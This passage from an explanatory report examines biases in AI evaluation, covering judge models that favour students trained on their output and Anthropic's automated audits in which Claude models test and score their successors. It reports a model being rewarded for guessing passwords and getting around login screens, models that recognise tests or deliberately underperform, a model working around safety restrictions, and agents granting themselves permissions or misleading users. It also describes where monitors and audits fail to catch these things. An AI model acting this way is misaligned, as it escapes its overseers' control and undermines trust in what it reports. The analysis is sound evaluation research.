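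The last row is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and a judge that chooses more randomly gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the leakage score however the models are related. Rewording the judges' instructions also changed some Arena-Hard scores, raising the one for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little.

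Leakage also grew with the judge's share of the training data. The researchers tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with the rest written by people or by other models, and found no level below which the bias disappeared. Smaller students generally showed more of it, perhaps because they pick up the judge's format more easily than its reasoning. Among Llama 3 students, average leakage was 26.8% with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% with 8 billion.

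The training method made a larger difference. The 23.6% figure comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. Leakage fell to 5.2% with direct preference optimisation, in which the teacher only chooses the better of two answers and the student learns to favour the kind it chose. When the student was given four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, with no training, leakage was −2.7%.

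### Rewarding a style without recognising it

Ordinary self-preference is fairly easy to suspect because the judge and the author have the same name. In preference leakage the names differ, and the judge may not be able to identify the connection either. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on the judge's output. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown one answer at a time, and 30% to 52% of the time when choosing between two answers, where guessing would give 50%.

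The answers did contain clues to which student wrote them, since a small text classifier trained on labelled examples identified the right one of three students 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Llama may also have detected some of these clues, because it was right only 30% of the time and reversing its choices would have made it right 70% of the time. So a judge can fail to identify its student and still give higher marks to the style it passed on, as the low-perplexity explanation predicts.

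To see what the judges were rewarding, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was removed, to 9.8% when the formatting was removed, and to 11.2% when only the wording was changed. For Llama and Gemini, the largest drop was from 18.8% to 14.5%. Surface features therefore explain up to about half of the bias in the first pair and less than a quarter in the second, though they could explain more if the rewriting left traces of the style behind.

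Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing. The higher leakage on programming may be because the judges compared answers by reading them, without test results. Leakage was also lower where the judges' stated reasons discussed completeness and higher where they discussed fairness. In a lease test, a judge would probably be more reliable on whether an answer gives the right notice period than on whether its advice is responsible.

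### When a model grades its successor

A developer creates the arrangement that Li and colleagues tested when it uses its current model to write or filter training data for the next one and then to grade that next model. Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1 may be an example, because Mythos 5.1 was trained on text from unnamed models that may have included Mythos 5.

Writing training data and filtering it probably carry different risks. A filter only decides which text to keep, so the closest experiment is the one in which the teacher chose between two answers, where leakage was 5.2%. A change in the judge's instructions could account for leakage that small, so the result is weak evidence of bias from filtering.

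Scoring answers during training can have a larger effect. In the HealthBench experiment from *Judging the Judges*, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores and the one trained on DeepSeek's were nearly equal, at 33.9% and 33.8%, when GPT-4o-mini was also the final grader. When GLM-5.3-Flash was the grader, the DeepSeek-trained model led by 33.2% to 30.8%. Changing the grader would therefore have changed the conclusion about which judge to use for training. But a model trained with Gemini and DeepSeek judges together also scored 2.5 points lower under GLM, so using the same model as training judge and final grader cannot explain every drop.

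A judge's scores can pass on its traits to a student model, even traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that had been given a liking for one animal passed that liking to a student by scoring lists of invented words or numbers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students acquired a teacher's value preferences when trained on its answers to general knowledge questions. Removing opinionated text from the training data would not have prevented either result.

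The most direct test with current models found no consistent favouritism. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching examples for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of the examples, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the resulting models on seven criteria. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on its predecessor's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the amount of that text grew. Of the 14 comparisons, one per criterion for each small model, three showed a clear change in that direction and six in the opposite direction. No criterion showed the expected change in both models.

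This test could easily have missed a bias. Every student had trained on at least 1,000 examples from Claude, so any favouritism that developed early would already have been present at the starting point. Both judges also used Claude's answers as the reference for correctness and completeness, which could have raised their scores for Claude-like answers. No dental expert graded the responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol was an outlier on several criteria.

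Evidence from public leaderboards is also weak. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna, a model distilled from GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With only three Vicuna models among the 41 compared, other differences between the leaderboards could easily produce a gap of that size.

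The risk that judges will favour frontier successors trained on their output is inferred from much smaller models. Larger students showed less leakage, and frontier training also uses tasks with checkable answers, where a judge's preferences matter less. But successors usually share a design and some training data with their predecessors, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that preferences passed more strongly and reliably between copies of the same model than between different models. Among models that handle images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, but it did not isolate the effect of training data.

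### Correcting or separating the judge

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured error bias as the share of cases where the judge wrongly chose GPT-4's side minus the share where it wrongly chose the other. The error bias was 17.8 without correction. Warning the judge to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3), and neither did paraphrasing (18.7). Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The best method, which estimated the judge's bias on similar labelled examples and adjusted its verdicts, lowered it to 7.3.

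It is unclear how far that success applies to leakage, because the paper describes the favoured side in one place as GPT-4's students and in another as GPT-4 itself, competing against those students. If the second description is correct, the method corrected ordinary self-preference rather than leakage. The method also needs human labels from similar tasks, which developers often lack.

A simpler remedy is to use one judge for training and another for testing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this for a ranking system, but acknowledges that the separation does not extend to what the judges learned in their original training. *CoEval* (2026) drops every judge that shares a developer with the tested model. This made no difference in the paper's own data, and it would not remove another company's judge even if the tested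 model had been trained on that judge's output.

### Distillation as a hidden tie

Evaluators often cannot look up whose text a model was trained on, though they can look up who made it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ancestry of modern models as heavily entangled. It cites reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and that Google found attackers using more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

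Their method for finding a teacher needs an earlier version of the student. For each candidate teacher, they measure how much more probable its answers are to the student than to the earlier version:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. In experiments with known teachers, this method identified the right one almost every time, and in one test 32 training examples were enough. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven publicly distilled models tested. When the researchers hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of them. Many companies hide their commercial models' reasoning, and outsiders rarely have the probabilities or earlier versions that the method requires.

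Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder than picking the teacher from a list. When the teacher was of a kind not used for calibration, the method was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B most resembled a student of DeepSeek-R1, which in turn showed signs of learning from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other. If the links are real, a panel with one judge each from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI could consist of models substantially related through distillation. Models can also make similar mistakes without distillation, so finding no teacher would not show that two models are independent.

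Developers can also mark a teacher's output before anyone trains on it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 96% to 100% of students trained on watermarked text from four teachers, with false alarms limited to 5%. In a broader test with 24 student designs and a 0.1% limit, it detected 45%. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) steers the teacher toward words that will be easiest to detect in a student later, even if the student's design is unknown. Neither method can detect students trained on unmarked text. For those models, an evaluator choosing a judge still depends largely on developers to disclose whose output they used.

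## Criteria that change after the outputs are seen

Evaluators who find a judge with no ties to the tested models must still decide what it should reward. They often decide only after reading some outputs, which may have changed their idea of a good answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed it while watching people use EvalGen, a tool they had built to help developers write automatic checks on a language model's output.

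### How grading changed the criteria

EvalGen starts from the prompt that a developer wants to test. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as a limit on length, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as a grader prompt. While it does so, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with those marks:

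alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a check catches, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. A check that rejects everything has perfect coverage but an alignment of zero.

Nine people who had built software with language models tried the tool on 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet. While grading, five of the nine wanted to change their criteria. They wanted to add criteria when they found unexpected kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require this only of most entities.

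A change like that can change scores a lot. Suppose a model names three entities per tweet, and each has an 80% chance of being a proper noun. The model passes 51% of the time if all three must be proper nouns, but 90% of the time if two are enough. A better model, with a 95% chance for each entity, goes from 86% to 99%, so the gap between the models shrinks from about 35 points to 10.

Sticking to the original criteria caused errors too. One participant twice described marking an output as bad without believing it was bad, just to be consistent with earlier marks.

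Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would lead people to settle on fixed criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. Their evidence comes from nine sessions of up to 40 minutes each. All the outputs came from one model, so the study could not test whether the revised criteria favoured that model over a competitor.

### Fair and unfair revisions

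Teachers often update a marking scheme when they discover a mistake that many students have made. A lawyer grading the hypothetical lease test might likewise add a criterion after finding that the chatbot cites laws from another country, a mistake nobody had anticipated. The addition is fair because such an answer harms tenants whichever chatbot wrote it.

But if the rubric asks for the exact notice period and the chatbot keeps writing "reasonable notice", the lawyer may start to find the phrase acceptable after fifty such answers. A competitor that gives the exact period then no longer gets the extra credit it deserves. The lawyer may be just as sincere in both cases.

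Changing criteria after seeing the outputs is riskiest when all the outputs come from one model. Its unusual mistakes can still prompt new criteria, but evaluators start to see its habits as normal and don't see what a better answer would have contained. They can reduce the risk by reading unlabelled outputs from several models before changing the criteria. They can also regrade every answer after a change and publish the scores under both the old and new criteria.

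### Keeping the questions a model can answer

The choice of questions can favour one model even if every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly. A pool of candidate questions might be half type A and half type B. If model X gets 90% of type A and 50% of type B right, and model Y gets 80% of both, Y leads by 80% to 70% on the whole pool.

Now keep every A question and one B question in ten. Out of 100 candidates, 50 A and 5 B remain, and X gets 45 + 2.5 = 47.5 of the 55 right. X now leads by 86% to 80%. If *k* is the share of B questions kept, X's score is:

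score of X = (90 + 50*k*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

This exceeds 80 whenever *k* is below one third.

An ordinary quality check could produce such a filter by accident. When a model keeps changing its answer to a question, the question may be ambiguous, so dropping it is sensible. But if X does the checking, it also removes clear questions that X finds hard. The table assumes that X has the same chance of success at each attempt, and that X takes the final test afresh:

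| Number of times in a row X must answer correctly | A questions kept | B questions kept | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75.7% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 80.6% | 80% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 86.5% | 80% |

Two correct answers in a row are enough to put the weaker model ahead. Real cases may be much milder. In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, models wrote easier passages when they also had to supply the translation, but the easier passages seemed to explain little of their advantage.

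### Rubrics built from a model's own answer

Another way to favour a model is to have it write a reference answer and then turn each point of that answer into a criterion. Suppose a lawyer wants eight points in an answer about ending a lease early. Model X usually makes points 1 to 5, and model Y makes points 3 to 8. The lawyer's rubric gives X 5 out of 8 (63%) and Y 6 out of 8 (75%). A rubric built from X's answer contains only points 1 to 5, so X gets 100% and Y gets 60%. Y earns nothing for points 6 to 8, which are missing from X's answer, and an independent judge applying this rubric would give the same scores.

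A person reviewing the rubric might not notice what is missing. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. That could mean the suggestions were good, or that the users found it easier to approve a plausible list than to think of what it lacked.

Shankar and colleagues also compared criteria chosen by people with criteria from SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses them without human input. They tested both sets on summaries of doctor-patient calls and descriptions of Amazon products. On the product descriptions, four checks based on the human-chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On the medical summaries, both sets caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though SPADE used five checks and the human-chosen set used three.

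SPADE had more checks but did not cover more of what mattered. It tested the medical summaries for a neutral tone, which the researchers had not thought worth checking. To find negative remarks about a product, it searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", which would miss complaints that used different words. The human-chosen criterion led to a grader prompt asking whether the whole description was positive.

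The comparison probably makes the human criteria look better than they are. The researchers chose those criteria, and two of them also judged which outputs were good, so they would naturally pick criteria that matched their own judgments. The experiment also covered only two tasks and used models from 2024, and newer models may write better criteria.

More recent evidence suggests that models agree with one another about quality more than they agree with experts. *TIGER* (2026) asked three models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two researchers with PhD-level expertise to choose between research ideas, then trained a separate scoring model on each one's preferences. The scoring models trained on AI preferences predicted AI choices 76% to 92% of the time, but the researchers' choices only 46% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A scoring model trained on either researcher's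 preferences predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time.

Two researchers are too few to represent a field, and choosing between ideas is different from writing a rubric. Still, the scoring model trained on the choices of Anthropic's Haiku predicted the Google model's choices 91% of the time, almost as well as the one trained on the Google model's own choices. If models' rubrics reflect this shared taste, having a model from another developer review them would not bring them much closer to what experts want.

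There is little direct evidence that evaluation criteria have drifted towards models' strengths from one generation to the next. The experiments above show how this drift could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. To test for it, researchers could have experts write a rubric before seeing any outputs, then have several generations of models write rubrics for the same tasks. They could then check whether later models' rubrics leave out more of what the models do badly.

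### Questions chosen because a model failed

A developer can also select in the opposite direction, by keeping questions that existing models get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe a Google test of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question, and at least one model in a panel of seven had to fail each variant. After removing questions that were hard for people, had unclear wording or had wrong answers, they had 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

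In the example with models X and Y, keeping only the questions that X fails at least once in four tries would retain 94% of type B but only 34% of type A. X's score would drop from 70% to 61%, while Y's would stay at 80%. As with OpenAI's safety tests built around older models' failures, this filter puts the panel's models at a disadvantage in any comparison. It also exaggerates how often they fail in everyday use.

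The main ranking of 18 models avoids the most obvious unfairness, since it includes none of the seven panel models and 16 of the 18 came out after the questions were finished. But newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The panel had three models each from Google and Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so questions that only OpenAI's models fail had fewer chances to be included. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place, which may just mean that they are better. Separate scores for the questions that each panel model had failed would help to show whether the choice of questions also helped them.

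The human scores were filtered too. Four people tried each of the 315 original candidate questions without calculators or other tools, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved, and human accuracy on the final set was 90.8%. Part of that rise is automatic, because they used the same answers to choose the questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, beating the human average even though the questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for earlier models. However, the human figure covers only the original questions, not the variants.

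The scoring rule also had a large effect. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the group. On single tries, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points, but on the strict measure it led by 29.4. Some of Opus's failures were refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as wrong because the questions are harmless. They also published scores that count refusals and other missing answers as correct, so readers can see how much that decision matters. With those scores, Opus rises from 63.0% to 67.4%, and only three pairs of neighbours in the whole ranking swap places.

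Google has other ties to the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, and Gemini generated the images for most of the picture questions. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed answers from every model that Gemini had marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. Because this review left out answers that Gemini had marked correct, it could not detect leniency towards Google's models. Another developer's model scored highest on the picture questions, so any such leniency did not decide first place there.

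### Can models judge safety research?

A model that designs evaluations also has to judge which questions are worth investigating. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

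When the researchers first judged the proposals independently, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that an expert would match the benchmark's labels on the resulting 92 pairs 77% of the time. Anthropic says it looked for cases where people agree, because the right answer is unclear when they disagree.

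Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs, and the lowest scored about 41%.

The gap between 77% and 60% depends partly on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Their filters favoured cases on which people agree, which raised the human figure. When they simulated other ways of limiting repeated proposals, the human figure ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

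Selection may also have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a model grader kept the best of every four. Later steps selected for variety and for similarity to proposals by human researchers. By the time people saw the proposals, the grader had already removed many that it could identify as weak, so the remaining differences in quality were more likely to be ones it could not detect. A judge that rates proposals the same way could do well on the original set and still score near chance on the remaining proposals. Models from other developers did no better than the Claude models, which counts against this explanation unless they rate proposals as Opus does, as *TIGER* suggests they might.

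Selecting for similarity also resembles using a rubric built from a reference answer, except that people wrote the references. Baig and colleagues thought this selection improved the proposals but made them less original compared with the human work.

Giving the models the rubric written for the researchers improved most of their scores, but they did not always follow it. Under the rubric, they were supposed to judge the idea itself, not how well it answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' stated reasons still relied on that question 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Scores can therefore be based on a different criterion even when experts have written a good one.

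Models do much better when an experiment can correct them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the tested model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding model runs them and reports the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. By contrast, *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose five inexpensive experiments based on a new paper and choose the best, and found no evidence that their choice was better than the first one they had written. So models can help improve an evaluation once there is a reliable measure of success, but their preferences are a poor basis for deciding what the evaluation should measure.

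### Revising until a model passes

Random variation alone can raise a model's score if its developer keeps revising a test until it likes the result. Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 70%. On a test of 200 questions, its score will typically vary by about 3 points either way. If the developer writes ten separate versions and publishes the one on which the chatbot does best, the expected score is about 75%. A developer would rarely do this openly, but it could look for problems in the test only when the score is disappointing, and have a plausible reason for each revision.

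The developer can get the same effect without changing the test, by choosing among versions of the model. Companies save snapshots of a model during training and run safety tests on many of them. In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 argued that this makes passing the tests weaker evidence of safety. If the results guide training, and the company stops once the model passes most of the tests, the released model will pass whether or not it is safe.

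The size of the problem depends on how often an unsafe model passes by luck. Say a safe snapshot passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. A single pass is then good evidence, because it is nine times as likely from a safe model. But if the company tests up to 20 snapshots and stops at the first pass, even a training run that produces only unsafe snapshots will yield a pass 88% of the time:

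1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A safe run is almost certain to yield at least one passing snapshot, so a pass is now only 1.14 times as likely from a safe run as from an unsafe one. This calculation treats the snapshots as independent, but snapshots from the same run resemble each other, so the real loss of evidence should be smaller.

The critic described two kinds of unsafe model that could survive this process. One has learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. The other recognises tests and behaves well in order to be released. Holding some tests back until the end would help with the first kind, but only once. If the model fails those tests, the company will presumably try to fix it, and the results will then have guided training.

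Members of the team behind the assessment replied that they had not trained Claude 4 against a fixed set of alignment tests. They kept changing their methods, and when one test had strongly influenced training, they relied more on others. They acknowledged that there were no tests they had deliberately ignored until the end. They also accepted that the objection still applies when the tests change, since a company could keep training until its best testers no longer find bad behaviour. They saw the assessment as a way to catch and report problems and had not offered it as proof that the model was safe.

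Anthropic has also said that its assessments avoid the tooling and prompts used in training. This makes it less likely that a model passes because it was trained on the same material, but the selection effect remains if the company uses the results to decide which snapshot to release or what to train next.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper in game theory, analyse how repeated testing gives a test away. In their model, an evaluator draws tasks from a private collection, and a developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to test. The developer then concentrates on those tasks and neglects others that matter to society. If each round reveals *k* tasks and there are *N* possible tasks in all, the loss after *t* rounds is limited by:

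loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt* ÷ (*kt* + *N*)

Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed each round, the upper limit on the loss reaches a sixth of its maximum after 10 rounds and half after 50. The actual loss could be much smaller. The formula assumes that the developer knows of every possible task and starts with a good idea of which ones matter.

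Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier: halving the number of tasks roughly doubles the variance. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep adding kinds of task they had previously missed, because new questions of the same kinds would not be enough. Their approach also relies on the developer not knowing the tests in advance. When a company tests its own models, that is true only if the people who train the models cannot see the tests.

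Training against tests can still produce real improvements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

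## Claude models auditing a new Claude model

Anthropic's broadest test of a new model's behaviour is also an audit made up of long conversations. In the audit it reported for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, one Claude model tried to get the new model to behave badly, and a separate judge, also a Claude model, scored the conversations. People had written most of the scenarios in advance.

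### What happens in a session

Each tested model went through about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Two investigator models each tried the conversation scenarios once, which is why the number of sessions is nearly double.

The investigator controls almost everything around the tested model. It can write the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), play the user, and invent tools and the results they return. It can also write earlier replies in the tested model's name to see whether the model continues in the same way. If one approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.

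In an audit of the hypothetical lease chatbot, a description might be "A landlord wants to read a tenant's messages and says the tenant has agreed." The investigator would play the landlord. If the chatbot asked for proof, the investigator could go back and, as the landlord, open with a forged note from the tenant. The judge would then read the whole session and score, among other things, how readily the chatbot accepted permission it could not verify.

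Some sessions use real tools on isolated computers. The tested model may operate a Linux desktop or work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's internal code. A few sessions continue real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless.

The judge scores the model in each session on several dozen qualities, including cooperation with fraud, false claims that a task is complete, warmth, and favouring itself or its developer. It scores nearly every quality in every session, even when the session is about something else, which makes the averages hard to interpret. If fraud comes up in 2% of sessions, and a model scores 5 out of 10 in those and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.1, which looks harmless although the model often helps with fraud when asked. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

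In that comparison, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It cooperated with misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 did, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore users' explicit limits.

### Mythos 5 as investigator and judge

Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards held every role except that of the tested model. They were the two investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. The audit presumably used the variant because a model with safeguards might refuse to play a convincing fraudster.

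Bias in an investigator is harder to correct than bias in a judge. If Anthropic suspects that the judge is biased, it can have another model or a person rescore the same transcripts. But if Mythos 5 has a bad habit that it does not recognise as bad, it may never test its successor for that habit, and there would be no transcripts of it to rescore. The handwritten scenarios reduce this risk because people chose most of the situations.

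Mythos 5 was also one of the models in the comparison, so it presumably judged its own sessions. It gave itself a worse overall score than it gave Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5, which is fairly good evidence that it didn't strongly favour itself.

The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is less reliable. If the judge is more lenient towards models that resemble it, and Mythos 5.1 resembles it more than Opus 5 does, then the new model's decline is larger than the audit shows. Leniency towards all Claude models would be even harder to notice, because it would make them all look safer without changing their order.

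When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as investigators and judges. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that assessment, Anthropic had always used a variant of the prior frontier model with fewer guardrails in earlier audits, to avoid having a model grade itself. The trends in the scores were consistent whichever model it used, and there was no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

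That check could show whether Mythos Preview judged itself more leniently than Opus 4.6 judged it, but not whether the two models shared some leniency. Under the September arrangement, the new model doesn't grade itself, but Mythos 5 is the only judge, so there is no second judge to compare it with.

An older model may also be too weak to find what a newer one can do. Before training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had used older models to test its computer-use environments, the simulated computers on which a model practises tasks. Some tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password, and they ended up rewarding Mythos 5.1 for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or for getting around the login in more drastic ways. The older models had not found some of these shortcuts, and Anthropic had not repeated the checks on old environments after improving its methods. Manual review caught the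 problem fairly early in the training run.

A fuller audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them. The company also found that weaker models discover more of the shortcuts when they have much more computing time and better tools and prompts, so a predecessor can become a better auditor without becoming more capable. It may still miss shortcuts that only the new model would try.

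### What the audit can miss

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots:

| Blind spot | Why the audit may miss problems |
|---|---|
| Realism | Anthropic chooses scenarios for what they might reveal, so they don't match everyday use |
| Flaws in the simulated computers | A flaw can tip off the model that it is in a test |
| Very long tasks | Models may take many turns to be talked into something, and coverage of long tasks is limited |
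| Several models working together | The investigator plays the other models, which may not behave as real ones would |
| Other languages | Most sessions are in English |
| Behaviour after a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) | The audit mostly checks whether users can misuse the model, not whether its behaviour changes in subtler ways |
| Impossible tasks | Models sometimes look for a way out of the test environment, and only some scenarios cover this |

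Starting more audit sessions from real ones would make the audit more realistic. Anthropic does this sparingly because the audit could become too closely fitted to a few situations, and because a new model would have to continue a conversation that an older model had begun in its own style.

None of the seven blind spots concerns the relationship between the investigator, the judge and the tested model, which is a significant omission when the same model fills two of those roles and is closely related to the third.

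Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including cases in which Claude models affected real systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents show that a good audit result doesn't rule out serious surprises. They aren't evidence that a judge from another developer would have done better, since the audit may never have produced a situation in which the behavior would appear.

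Even a perfect judge would miss some behaviour because it is rare. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, the chance that 4,100 sessions would contain no example is:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁴¹⁰⁰ = 0.66

The audit would miss the behaviour about two times in three. Rates this low do occur. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. The investigator tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in an audit should usually be higher, but only for behaviour that somebody has thought of provoking.

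The tested model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic looked for this in an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary words. In one session from the audit, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to talk to other people and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the tool repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. One description of the reply was "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt".

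The model might have treated a real user just as well, but the session is weaker evidence of that than it first appears. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In other transcripts, the snapshot complied even though the tool's output suggested it had recognised the setting as a fake one designed to test whether it would refuse.

Claude models did much of this analysis too. A Claude-based investigator used the tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it wrote. Claude then sorted the findings for human review. The reviewers could reject a finding that made no sense, but they were unlikely to discover something the earlier steps had missed.

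In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the new model had deliberately done badly. It flagged 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts, and a researcher read them and found one genuine case. Two other flags seem to have arisen because Sonnet 4.6 had seen only part of a long transcript. The researcher's review is therefore good evidence about Sonnet 4.6's false alarms, but no evidence about what it missed in the other 980 or so transcripts. Reading a random sample of those would have given some idea of what it missed.

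The Mythos 5.1 assessment generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them, sampled in several ways, but most of the conclusions about the new model still depend on a Claude model having read the transcripts correctly.

### Telling the judge that Claude wrote the transcript

Anthropic tests its judges for one kind of favouritism with the experiment described earlier, which changes only the stated author of a transcript. The prompt attributes the transcript to either Claude or another company's leading model, and the judge scores how safely the AI agent in the transcript behaved.

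In the April version of the test, the transcripts came from a small Claude Haiku-class model. Anthropic did not test this model as a judge, so no judge could recognise its own work. Some transcripts showed unacceptable behaviour, such as an agent giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. In some of the test's four variants, the system prompt included a reminder that the judge was Claude.

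Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts it believed a Claude model had written, especially after such a reminder. Sonnet 4.6 did so noticeably in three of the four variants. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed a difference of less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

Mythos 5.1 showed a leniency of 0.1 points in the September test, making it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a bias of this kind that chance is unlikely to explain. The bias was small, however, and in April Anthropic had described differences of up to 0.2 points as "very marginal". The two versions of the test may also use different transcripts, so comparing their exact figures would not mean much.

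A bias of 0.1 points would hardly change the audit's conclusions. In the fraud example, it would lower a model's score from 5 to 4.9 in the sessions where fraud came up, and its average from 0.1 to 0.098. The bias would also apply equally to every Claude model in the comparison. It could matter more if a Claude judge compared a Claude model with a competitor and their scores were nearly tied.

The bias was also found in Mythos 5.1, which had no part in judging this audit. Mythos 5, the judge, presumably did not show it clearly, since Mythos 5.1 was the first model after Opus 4.7 to do so. The result is more relevant to later audits. If Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, that audit would have had the same small leniency. Anthropic is still checking for such problems. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the newer models' system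 card, has separate sections on the behavioural audit and on self-serving bias.

### Does the author's name matter most?

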